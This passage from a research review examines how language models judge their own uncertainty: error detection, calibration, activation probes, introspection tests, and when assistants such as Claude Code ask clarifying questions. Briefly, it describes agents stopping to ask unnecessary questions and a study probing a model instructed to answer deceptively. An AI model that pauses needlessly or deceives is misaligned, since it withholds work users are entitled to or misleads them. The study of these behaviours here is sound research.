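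Ackerman's findings are compatible with those of Moran and Whiting. Ackerman controlled for how hard a question looks to people, while Moran and Whiting compared each model with other models. A question may look easy to people but be hard for language models in general, perhaps because the answer rarely appears in training text. Passing on such a question would count as self-knowledge in the Delegate Game but as shared difficulty in the pairwise test. Adding other models' accuracy to Ackerman's controls would show how much of the measured self-knowledge remains once shared difficulty is accounted for.

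### Noticing an error partway through

A model that works in steps can notice a mistake before it answers. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested whether four small models do this on mathematics problems that they solved on some attempts but not on others. After each step, the model stated its confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step in each failed solution, and agreed with a human check on the exact step in 28 of 30 cases.

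At the first wrong step, the models' average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Llama-3.1-8B's confidence dropped by at least 10 points at 8.7% of its errors, compared with 4.1% of similar correct steps. The other three models' confidence almost never dropped. Among steps at the same position in a solution, the AUROC for telling wrong steps from correct ones was between 0.50 and 0.56.

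Theron then changed the stated confidence and let the model continue from the same point. The table shows how often the final answer was right when the stated confidence was 95% and when it was 10%.

| Model | Right answers after a wrong step, 95% → 10% | Right answers after a sound step, 95% → 10% | Share of doubts that must be justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% | 36% |
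| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% | 45% |

All four models recovered more often when the text in front of them expressed doubt, but unjustified doubt led them to abandon sound work. The last column gives the point at which the two effects cancel out:

share = loss on sound steps / (gain on wrong steps + loss on sound steps)

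For Llama, the break-even point is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. If fewer than 56% of the doubts concern real errors, expressing them does more harm than good.

Theron concludes that these models are limited more by failing to detect errors than by failing to repair them. The experiment gives better evidence that the models miss errors than that repair is the smaller problem, since even when the inserted text said outright that the step contained an error, they reached the right answer in at most 43% of continuations. A model's stated percentage may also be a poor measure of whether it has detected an error. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that stated confidence barely differed between wrong and right reasoning (4.55 against 4.87 out of 5), although a probe of the models' internal activity could tell them apart.

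Models trained to reason at length do better, at least with errors that someone else has planted. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open models while they were reasoning correctly and inserted a faulty step, a false fact or irrelevant text. The models usually still reached the right answer, and they often wrote something like "Wait, no" just after the insertion. When another program rewrote the earlier reasoning to sound more assertive without changing its content, the models expressed less doubt and gave fewer right answers.

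Planted errors may be easier for a model to notice than its own, since a different model wrote the faulty steps and all nine models could solve every problem. In one example, a model also wrote "Wait" after a correct inserted step. A right answer doesn't prove that the model noticed the error, either. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes explicit correction from silent bypass, in which a model reaches the right answer without mentioning the error. Models explicitly corrected the inserted error in only 27% of continuations.

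Reasoning models are also better at finding errors in a finished solution. Von Recum and colleagues report that, on one test, o3 found the first wrong step in 91% of arithmetic solutions and GPT-4 in 44%. On word sorting, o3 scored 64% and GPT-4 scored 35%.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Studies disagree about whether more reasoning makes a model's confidence more accurate, but two found evidence that it does. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) compared different models and found that the correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) tested models on tasks with several solutions. Models that reasoned at length became less confident as the tasks got harder, while those that reasoned briefly stayed confident even as they missed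 more solutions.

However, giving the same model more time to reason sometimes makes its confidence less accurate. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Lacombe et al., 2026) found that larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident, because accuracy fell while confidence stayed high. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after they solved a problem. Solving the problem first made little difference on trivia, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was substantially less well calibrated after solving logic problems.

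The difference between reasoning models and ordinary ones may therefore come from their training rather than the length of their reasoning. Extra steps should help when they can expose a mistake, as in checking a sum. They can't supply a fact the model never learned, which would explain the trivia result. They can also make a wrong answer look better supported, which may have happened on the logic problems.

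### Reconstructing the question from the reasoning

All these methods assume that the model has understood the question. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, start from the opposite assumption, that a model often fails because it answers a different question from the one the user asked. Their method, trace inversion, works as follows:

1. The model reasons about the user's question.
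2. The model receives only that reasoning and writes the question it appears to answer.
3. Three automatic checks compare the two questions. One measures how similar they are in meaning, another asks the model to compare them, and a separate model checks whether the original supports the reconstruction.
4. If most of the checks find a mismatch, the system abstains.

If the office assistant's reasoning is all about the budget meeting, the reconstructed request might be "book the usual room for the budget meeting". The word "budget" shows what the assistant has assumed.

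Gourabathina and colleagues tested four models on nine sets of questions, some of which had no answer. They counted a decision as correct if the system answered when the model would be right or abstained when it would be wrong. Trace inversion did best in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set. With gpt-oss-120b, it made the correct decision 76% of the time on average, compared with 65% for the best alternative and 61% for a method based on the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Its performance also dropped less than the other methods' did on sets with unanswerable questions.

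It is less clear that the method works for the proposed reason. It also did well on ordinary knowledge tests, where a model can understand a question and still not know the answer, so a mismatch between the reconstructed request and the original may sometimes just reflect confused reasoning. The method should also miss any mistake that the user and the model share. For example, if the user wrongly assumes a cancelled meeting is still on and the model's reasoning never questions it, the reconstructed request will match the original.

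Gourabathina and colleagues use a mismatch only as a reason to abstain. In the booking example, the assistant could also use the mismatch to choose a clarifying question about the added word, such as "Do you mean the budget meeting?"

### Confidence about what the user meant

Except for some of the sets used to test trace inversion, these experiments score answers to questions with a known meaning. They measure whether a model can tell that an answer is right for the question as the test understands it. When a request has several readings, the chance of giving the user what they want has two parts:

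P(right for the user) = P(right reading) × P(right answer for that reading)

A model can be equally likely to answer two questions correctly but need to respond to them differently. For example, a user who asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* may be equally likely to mean the 1967 film or the 2016 film. Even if the model is well calibrated and 98% sure that Scarlett Johansson voiced the snake in the 2016 film, her name is the right answer only 0.5 × 0.98 = 49% of the time. The model may also have a 49% chance of correctly answering a clear question about a fact it barely remembers. It should ask the user which film they mean in the first case and search for the fact in the second.

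A model can't decide which of these to do from a single confidence score, and Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that such scores are a poor guide to whether a question is ambiguous. Even a perfectly calibrated model could book the wrong meeting with 98% confidence if it doesn't consider what else the user might mean. An assistant therefore needs a separate estimate of the user's possible meanings, such as the one Zhang and Choi get from simulated replies.

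## Evidence from inside the model

A model's reply may not include everything the model has computed about a request. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which may differ between clear and ambiguous requests even when the replies sound equally sure. Researchers can record the activations of open models and look for such differences. Finding one could help explain why models recognise ambiguity more often than they ask about it.

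### How a probe works

A language model represents each piece of text as a list of several thousand activations, which it updates in a series of layers. To build a probe for ambiguity, researchers record the activations *h* at one layer for several hundred questions labelled ambiguous or clear. They then fit a weight for each activation so that a simple formula predicts the label:

P(ambiguous) = σ(w · h + b)

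The term *w · h* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The model itself doesn't change. Researchers then test the probe on new questions.

A probe can find information that is missing from a model's output, because the model's activations contain much more than it needs to choose its next word. The probe also learns from labelled examples what to look for, while the model's training may never have rewarded it for asking a question when the same pattern appears. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), probes predicted whether a model would fail a task without a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models, even where the model could not express its need for the tool in its output.

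Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, trained probes to detect ambiguity in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes classified 91% to 97% of new questions correctly. But each clear question was an ambiguous one with a detail added, such as "in Russia" after "Who was the president in 1989?", so a probe could score well by detecting the extra detail. The probes that Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained on AmbigQA's own labels did much worse, which suggests that ambiguity itself is harder to detect.

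### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A successful probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the label. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 patient descriptions, 144 of which contained a medical hazard. The model flagged 45% of the hazards, while a probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98. They conclude that the model has nearly perfect knowledge that it fails to act on.

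The gap is probably smaller than that. A physician had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only where a text came from would already have an AUROC of 0.83:

(1 + 132/144 − 68/256) / 2 = 0.83

Even when a probe finds the right information in a model's activations, the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the reply changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality* with Gemma-2-9B, which was told to answer deceptively when judging statements true or false. They split its activations into 16,384 features and ranked these twice, by their weight in a truth probe and by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer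 than one. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only in the probe ranking flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

Another common intervention is steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activations as the model runs. Zhang, Duan and colleagues steered models on ambiguous questions that the models had previously answered directly. Changing three activations in Llama-3.1-8B made it ask for clarification or decline on 52% of the AmbigQA questions. Changing one activation had a smaller effect in Mistral-7B (18%) and Gemma-7B (13%). The researchers derived the steering pattern partly from questions the model had abstained on, so the pattern may represent a tendency to abstain more than a recognition of ambiguity.

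Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, also steered a model on clear questions. They derived their pattern from pairs of questions that differed in a single phrase, such as "the film *Casino Royale*" and "the 2006 film *Casino Royale*". When they asked Qwen3-4B about "the bill" introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, it confidently gave a date. After steering, it asked which bill the user meant. However, steering also made the model abstain more often on clear questions, so there is little sign that it made the model better at telling when to ask, rather than just more likely to ask.

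Steering is even less reliable as a way to correct mistakes. The most successful method that Basu and colleagues tried on Qwen2.5-7B fixed 19 of 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) tried 29 versions of steering on a type of medical reasoning error that a probe could partly detect, and none helped. A probe of the same model's activations still helped somewhat in deciding which answers to withhold, with an AUROC of 0.61 on new questions.

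### Training models to predict their accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. For each question, they calculated two quantities from the probabilities that the model assigned to the options. Accuracy is the probability of the correct option. Consistency is how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

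consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here *H* is the entropy of the probabilities and *M* is the number of options. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. The two quantities can be very different, as these examples with four options show:

| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each other option | 0.97 | 0.88 |
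| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each other option | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% on every option | 0.25 | 0 |

Yax and colleagues first asked the models to state how likely they were to be right. These estimates barely tracked actual accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. They then fine-tuned each model together with a probe on its last layer until the probe's output matched the original model's accuracy. On test questions from categories left out of training, the correlation between the probe's output and that accuracy was 0.73.

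Some of this rise may come from the change in method, because the first figure comes from a number the model wrote and the second from a probe. The fine-tuned versions also lost the ability to answer questions, so in practice a fine-tuned version would have to run beside the original model to estimate its confidence.

What the estimator had learned depended on the distance between the test questions and the training questions. These are the correlations for one model, Qwen3.5-9B:

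| Test questions | Correlation of confidence with accuracy | Correlation of confidence with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The medical test covered specialties absent from training, such as ophthalmology. The arithmetic test also used a new category, but it was very similar to the ones in training. Confidence tracked accuracy on the arithmetic test, but it tracked consistency on the medical test.

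To check whether confidence depended on how similar the questions were to those in training, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all the subjects. In models trained on arithmetic, confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. Across more than 38,000 test questions, confidence shifted gradually from tracking accuracy to tracking consistency as the questions became less similar to those in training.

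Consistency is often a good substitute for accuracy, because a competent model usually puts most of its probability on the right option. This is why confidence on medical questions still had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy. Consistency fails as a substitute when a model is reliably wrong. In the second row of the table of examples, the model's consistency is 0.88, the same as it would be if its most frequent answer were correct. An assistant that searches or asks for help only when its estimated confidence is below 0.8 would do neither here. Repeating the question wouldn't expose the mistake either, because the answer would nearly always be the same.

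The same problem can affect clarifying questions. If a model always takes "the snake in the Jungle Book" to mean the one in the 2016 film, its answers will be highly consistent, and it won't ask which version the user means.

Yax and colleagues explain the result by noting that a model has access only to its own beliefs. It may have learned a falsehood from its training text as firmly as a fact, and both can produce the same internal signal. The probe can do better on questions similar to those it was trained on because it has learned how the model performs on such questions, much as an outside observer could. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy. The consistency signal is therefore present well before the model's final output.

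The models were small, mostly with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and answered without written reasoning. A larger model that works through a problem might detect some of its confident errors. Consistency was also easy to calculate because the multiple-choice format lists every possible answer, which an ordinary request does not.

### Testing for shortcuts in self-knowledge

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to report their knowledge in words. The model answers a trivia question in one conversation and says in a separate one whether it knows the answer. The training method, ESMA, makes many copies of the model with small random changes to their weights, scores each copy, and moves the model toward the copies that scored best. The reward for each question is:

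| | The model says it knows | The model says it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer is right | 2 | 1 |
| Its answer is wrong | 0 | 1 |

With this reward, a model gains nothing by making mistakes on purpose. If the reward depended only on whether the two replies matched, the model could get the maximum reward by answering every question wrong and claiming not to know any of the answers.

Park and colleagues measured sensitivity with a form of d′, which compares how often a model claims to know the answer when it is right with how often it does so when it is wrong. In five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, sensitivity ranged from 0.04 to 0.64 before training and from 0.89 to 1.02 after. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 without this training. Even the best of the trained models, Qwen2.5-3B, was wrong on 30% of the questions it said it could answer and right on 31% of those it said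 it couldn't.

They tested several shortcuts that could have produced the improvement, including a general habit of claiming knowledge. Gemini 3 Flash claimed to know the answer to 96% of the questions, and its claims matched its results 91% of the time because it usually answered correctly. Its d′ was only 0.68, which shows that this habit alone does not produce a high score on the measure. They also checked whether the improvement depended on the prompt's wording by using a new format in which the model could reply "I don't know" instead of answering. Finally, they tested other sets of questions and languages other than English.

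A model might claim knowledge whenever a topic looks familiar. To control for this, Park and colleagues first taught models fictional facts, then applied ESMA using only real trivia. The models also became better at judging which questions about the fictional facts they could answer.

These controls make it unlikely that the models learned a trick tied to one topic or format, but they don't rule out that the models are reporting how consistent their answers are. A model that has learned a fictional fact will probably answer questions about it consistently in any format. Consistency was the signal that transferred best in the study by Yax and colleagues, so it may also be what ESMA taught models to report. A direct test would check whether the trained models still claim to know the answers to questions they reliably get wrong.

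### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

Some questions have no right answer to know, such as those that rest on a false assumption. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, examined whether models have separate signals for a wrong answer and an unanswerable question. Wagner gave five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions from a benchmark called SelfAware. Each question received a confidence score, based on the probabilities of the words in the model's answer, and an answerability score from a probe. These are the average scores for Gemma 2 2B, on a scale centred near zero:

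| Type of question | Confidence in the answer | Answerability |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, and the model was right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, but the model was wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence was high for right answers but hardly differed between wrong answers and unanswerable questions. Answerability separated unanswerable questions from the rest but was almost the same for right and wrong answers. The other models showed a similar pattern. An assistant that monitors only its confidence therefore can't tell whether it should look up a fact or tell the user that the question has no answer.

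The probes separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for confidence. But many of SelfAware's unanswerable questions are philosophical, and a classifier based only on the words of each question scored 0.87. Wagner therefore ran a second test on real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which contained a false assumption. The word-based classifier scored 0.59 and the probes 0.69 to 0.73, while confidence was near chance at 0.50 to 0.58. An internal signal seems to exist, but it is much weaker than the first test suggested.

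Wagner didn't alter the activations, so the study can't show whether the models use this signal. A separate program can use it, however. When Llama-3.1-8B was told to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the questions that contained one, but also 57% of the sound ones. Wagner then used a probe to select which questions came with the instruction. With this change, the model challenged 42% of the questions with false assumptions and 14% of the sound ones.

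In a test with equal numbers of questions with and without false assumptions, the share of challenges that were justified rose from 56% to 75%, which is less than the rough tripling of precision that Wagner describes. If a quarter of the questions had false assumptions, as on the forum, the share would rise from 30% to 50%.

The model's signal for ambiguity may be partly separate from its signal for unknown facts. Itai and colleagues compared the pattern they found for ambiguous questions with the one for questions about things the model could not know. The similarity was 0.16, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Steering with the ambiguity pattern also affected how often the model abstained on unknown facts, so the two are not fully independent.

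### Whether models can report their internal states

A probe needs access to a model's activations. It would be simpler if the model could describe them accurately, but *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models may make up such descriptions. The paper tests the descriptions by adding the activation pattern for a known concept while the model is working, then asking the model about its internal state. Because the researcher knows which concept was added, they can check the model's report against it.

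Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, made this test easier to score. The model reads a text with ten labelled positions. The researchers either add a concept's pattern at one position or change nothing, and the model must name the position or answer "none". The text is the same in every case, so it gives no clue. These are averages over six ways of labelling the positions:

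| Model | Named the right position (chance is 10%) | Reported a change when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 12% |

All three models did much better than chance. They did worse than chance at naming the position when the researchers added a random pattern of the same strength, so they weren't simply reacting to the size of the disturbance. But their reports were unreliable. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama reported a change in 87% of the untouched runs.

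The success rates are also inflated because Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that models had located best in earlier trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts in a similar experiment, and the model detected 258 of them less than 32% of the time. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that models often noticed an added concept but named the wrong one.

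Zou and colleagues also traced how the reports arise. One group of 32 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, influences whether the model reports any change. One or two heads in a later layer help select the location. Resetting the first group could make the model answer "none" even when the later heads still carried the location. A model can therefore have information about its internal state but not report it because a separate mechanism blocks the report. Something similar might happen when a model recognises an ambiguity but doesn't ask about it, though this experiment did not test that.

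Noticing a planted change is also easier in one respect than noticing missing information. The change adds something unusual to the activations, and a model could pass the test by detecting that something is out of place. If an employee forgets to say how long a meeting will last, the activations may contain nothing unusual to detect.

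## Records of real conversations and deployed systems

Benchmarks that deliberately leave out information test what a model does when it has to ask, but they can't measure how often it asks in ordinary work, where the user may be in a hurry. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of real sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to examine when the agent stops to ask the user a question and when the user interrupts it.

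### When Claude Code stops to ask

In a sample of about 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but that increase was smaller. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a sign that the model is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty.

But a complex task also gives an agent more occasions to ask. An agent with a 2% chance of stopping after each step would stop at least once in 18% of ten-step tasks and 40% of 25-step tasks, even if it couldn't tell which steps were uncertain. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because users also have more chances to interrupt a long task and their interruption rate rose less, though they may watch long tasks less closely.

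To find out why Claude Code stopped, Anthropic had Claude examine 500,000 completed turns and group the reasons. (A turn is the stretch of work between one start and the next stop.) These were the most common:

| Reason for stopping | Share | What the agent needs from the user |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | A preference |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | A fact the user can look up or produce |
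| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The meaning, or a missing detail |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Access |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission |

Only the 13% for vague or incomplete requests closely matches what most benchmarks test. An agent that offers a choice between approaches may be unsure what the user prefers, or it may be handing over a decision it could have made itself. An agent that seeks approval may have understood the request fully. Anthropic largely equates clarification questions with stops by Claude in its comparison, so requests for access or approval may account for some of the increase on complex tasks.

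Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it stops. One such feature is Plan Mode, in which Claude shows the user a plan before it starts work. Claude also classified the sessions, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them to check its work. Claude might rate a session as more complex because it contains many questions, which would produce some of the pattern. The sessions come from one company's product, and nearly all of them involve software.

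### Why the records are compatible with poor benchmark scores

With default settings and a slightly later model, Claude Code passed only 3% of the tasks in HiL-Bench, none of which can be completed without asking questions. Both results can be right, because the records measure how often an agent asks, while the benchmark measures how many of the necessary questions it asks. Suppose an agent asks one question in every ten simple tasks and one in every five complex ones. It asks twice as often on complex tasks, but if each complex task is missing two necessary details, the agent has asked about at most 10% of those details.

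Missing information is also easier to recover from in real work than in HiL-Bench, which leaves out any gap that a sensible default would fill and has nobody to step in when an agent guesses wrong. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by Claude Code users, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and 5% were changes of requirements.

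Most mistakes may also be possible to undo. Anthropic examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. In theory, an assistant should ask less when mistakes are easier to correct. But a reversible mistake can still waste time, as when a programmer has to delete a day's code because it rests on a wrong assumption.

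### How people ask, compared with models

An assistant that seldom asks might be behaving as a person would. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, tested this with conversations between pairs of people building structures in Minecraft. In each pair, the architect can see the target structure but can't touch the blocks, so the builder works from the architect's typed instructions. For 100 of these conversations, the study combined existing labels for questions with labels for ambiguous references, such as "that" or "the red end".

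People asked 182 clarification questions and another 218 questions to confirm something. Most were about the task, such as what colour the blocks should be or which way a row should run. People hardly ever asked about ambiguous references. The study counted 40 such references, and only one was close to the subject of a later clarification question.

Asking a question often would not have helped. When an architect says "that's perfect", the builder doesn't need to know what "that" covers. But guessing sometimes caused extra work. After one architect wrote "now the same thing on the other side", the builder guessed and later had to make extensive changes. Given the same conversation, a model asked whether it should mirror the blocks across a particular plane.

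Madge and colleagues conclude that models ask more about references and less about the task, the reverse of what people do. The evidence for the first part is modest. The best model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, asked a relevant question about 5 of 16 ambiguous references to objects and places, and the human builders asked about none. The evidence for the second is weaker, because the researchers don't count the models' relevant questions about the task. In several of their examples, a model asks about colour or orientation just as the person did.

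The prompt may explain some of the difference. It required models playing the builder to include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear, and the mandatory reply format had a space for one. The models were also small or old by current standards, and only one person judged whether their questions were relevant.

Human builders differed most clearly from the models in that they often placed the blocks and then asked "like that?", and sometimes guessed what was coming, with questions such as "are we repeating the structure?" Checking afterwards makes sense here because blocks are easy to move and the architect can judge a finished row at a glance. An office assistant could also book a room before checking, but it should ask before emailing all fourteen guests because it can't take the email back.

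Jung, Mun and colleagues, in *How Do LLMs Ask Questions?*, studied a more casual setting, the Reddit forum r/NoStupidQuestions. They had models from six families reply to 3,564 posts from 2024, then compared the questions in those replies with the questions Reddit users had asked in their comments. One of the models compared, o3, sorted all the questions by purpose, including its own. Its labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 136.

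Some models, including GPT-4o, asked far fewer questions than people. Others asked many, but mostly rhetorical questions and requests for information. All the models phrased suggestions as questions less often than people did, and they also asked for confirmation less often. Questions that challenge the person who posted were almost absent, at under 0.04%, and none of the three alternative prompts reliably produced more. One of those prompts, which encouraged models to ask questions when needed, raised the share of requests for information to as much as 85 percentage points above the human level.

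The models' questions also served a different purpose from people's. People's requests for information were usually short and stood alone, often just "why?" Models tended to put questions inside or at the end of a long reply, such as "Would you like to know more about…?" Because a question that follows a complete answer can't improve that answer, counting every question would overstate how often models request information needed for a reply.

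But Reddit users are an imperfect standard for an assistant. Many people comment on the same post, none of them has to solve the poster's problem, and some ask only out of curiosity. Half of the posts were also chosen because they had drawn several questions. The comparison shows that models ask differently from people, but copying Reddit's mix of questions would not necessarily make an assistant more useful.

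Grounding is linguists' term for what speakers do to make sure they understand each other, such as asking clarifying and follow-up questions. A model that skips this responds as if it and the user already understand each other, which may not be true. According to Jung and colleagues, Shaikh and colleagues found in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024) that prompts could make models ask more questions, but often brought them no closer to human behaviour or moved them further from it.

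Shaikh and colleagues also repeated the training of Zephyr, an open model, and found that training on preference data made it ask fewer questions. The data contained few questions, and annotators tended to prefer replies without them. This supports Zhang, Knox and Choi's speculation that models learn not to ask because annotators undervalue questions. The effect may not be universal, since in the Reddit study OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 made fewer requests for information and confirmation after fine-tuning, but Llama 4 made more.

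### What developers say they want

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 tells the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, the same trade-off as in decision theory, but without numbers. The assistant should first try to fill a gap from the context or a trusted source. If it is still unsure, it should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help. It should ask first when the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the request is too unclear to attempt.

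The document gives examples:

| Request | What OpenAI wants |
|---|---|
| Help with a Valentine's Day card for a husband | Ask about the tone and any special memories |
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may mean another Rochester |
| The roster of the Giants | Ask which team, or answer fully, unless earlier conversations show which team the user follows |
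| Translate code into JavaScript and output only the code | Choose a likely setting for the code and don't ask |
| Unsubscribe from newsletters and delete old promotional emails | Propose a version that is easy to undo, and ask before starting |

The Rochester and Giants requests are both ambiguous, but OpenAI wants different responses to them, and the document doesn't explain why. Perhaps users are much more likely to mean one Rochester than the other, while several teams called the Giants are well known. A test that counts only clarifying questions would mark the recommended reply about Rochester as a failure to ask. Some of the low rates of asking in single-question tests may therefore reflect behaviour that developers want.

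This advice has the lowest level of authority in the document, so a developer's instructions or even the context can override it. If a developer wants output that goes straight into another program, the assistant should proceed despite some ambiguity. For agents, OpenAI wants the user and the assistant to agree at the start on what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must pause. For example, before booking a trip to London, the assistant sends one message to confirm the dates, the hotel area and a $4,000 limit.

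OpenAI has since revised the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a version of 18 December 2025, which mainly added principles for users under 18, and one of 18 August 2026, which clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Neither announcement mentions a change to the advice on clarifying questions. For developers whose model answers ambiguous requests too confidently, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* suggests prompting the model either to ask up to three precise questions or to present two or three interpretations with labelled assumptions.

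Anthropic's published guidance leans more toward pausing. Its account of how it builds agents describes training scenarios that put Claude in ambiguous situations and reward it for pausing instead of assuming. The account also quotes the constitution that guides Claude's training, which favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed". Anthropic wants Claude to look up what it can and ask the user about preferences or intent, but not to ask constantly, because an agent that stops at every doubt loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful.

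The two companies probably differ less than this suggests. OpenAI's preference for attempting the task applies mainly to chat, and OpenAI also tells agents to be cautious when the user's goals are unclear and a mistake would be hard to undo.

Anthropic presents the higher rate of questions on complex tasks as a sign of what its training achieves. The session records can't show that the training caused this, because the study doesn't compare Claude with a version that lacked it. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

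### How users react

Anthropic says that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests for approval, and that Plan Mode addresses this by letting them approve a whole plan at once. OpenAI similarly warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions could train them to confirm everything. Neither company gives figures for this effect.

In the Claude Code records, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Users also interrupted more as they gained experience, from 5% of turns at around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Experienced users seem to prefer stepping in when something looks wrong to approving each action in advance. However, approving an action is different from answering a clarifying question, so a user who is tired of approving actions may still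 be glad when the agent asks which database to change.

OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 in January 2026 after observing that people preferred faster responses. In March it made GPT-5.3 Instant use fewer phrases such as "If you want…", which resemble the closing offers that Jung and colleagues found in models' replies. That month it also released a feature that lets GPT-5.4 Thinking show its plan early, so that users can redirect it while it works. Like Plan Mode, this lets users correct a wrong assumption even if the model doesn't identify it and ask.

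In the image study by Pranav M R and colleagues, the 76 participants could stop answering clarifying questions whenever they liked. On average they answered about three to five per picture, depending on the model, so they tolerated a few questions when the task was to convey a detailed picture. The researchers didn't ask whether participants welcomed the questions, and someone who wants a quick answer at work may have less patience than a volunteer in an experiment.

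### Questions that nobody asked

A log contains the questions an assistant asked, but it doesn't mark where the assistant should have asked and didn't. If the office assistant books a room for the wrong one of two meetings, the session ends with a successful booking and a confirmation. The employee may discover the mistake the next day and fix it by phone, so the mistake never appears in the log.

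Interruptions reveal some of these cases. When a user interrupts to supply missing context, the agent may have missed a chance to ask for it. But that group, 32% of interruptions, also includes corrections of Claude's errors, and it covers only what users noticed while the agent was working. A fall in interruptions could mean that the agent makes fewer wrong assumptions or that people check less. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better work by the agent is the likelier explanation, although Claude also judged which sessions had succeeded.

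Unnecessary questions are nearly as hard to count. Researchers can see from a log that the user chose the second of two approaches, but not whether the agent would have chosen it without asking, or whether the user cared. To measure either kind of mistake, researchers need to know what the user wanted, so they could ask users after a session which of the agent's assumptions were wrong and which of its questions were worth answering.

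## The argument that questioning the frame differs from asking within it

Suppose a manager asks an assistant for a sales report. The assistant could ask "Which date should the report cover?" or "Is a report what you need?" The first question asks for a detail missing from the request, while the second might reveal that the manager only wants one figure for a meeting that afternoon and doesn't need a report.

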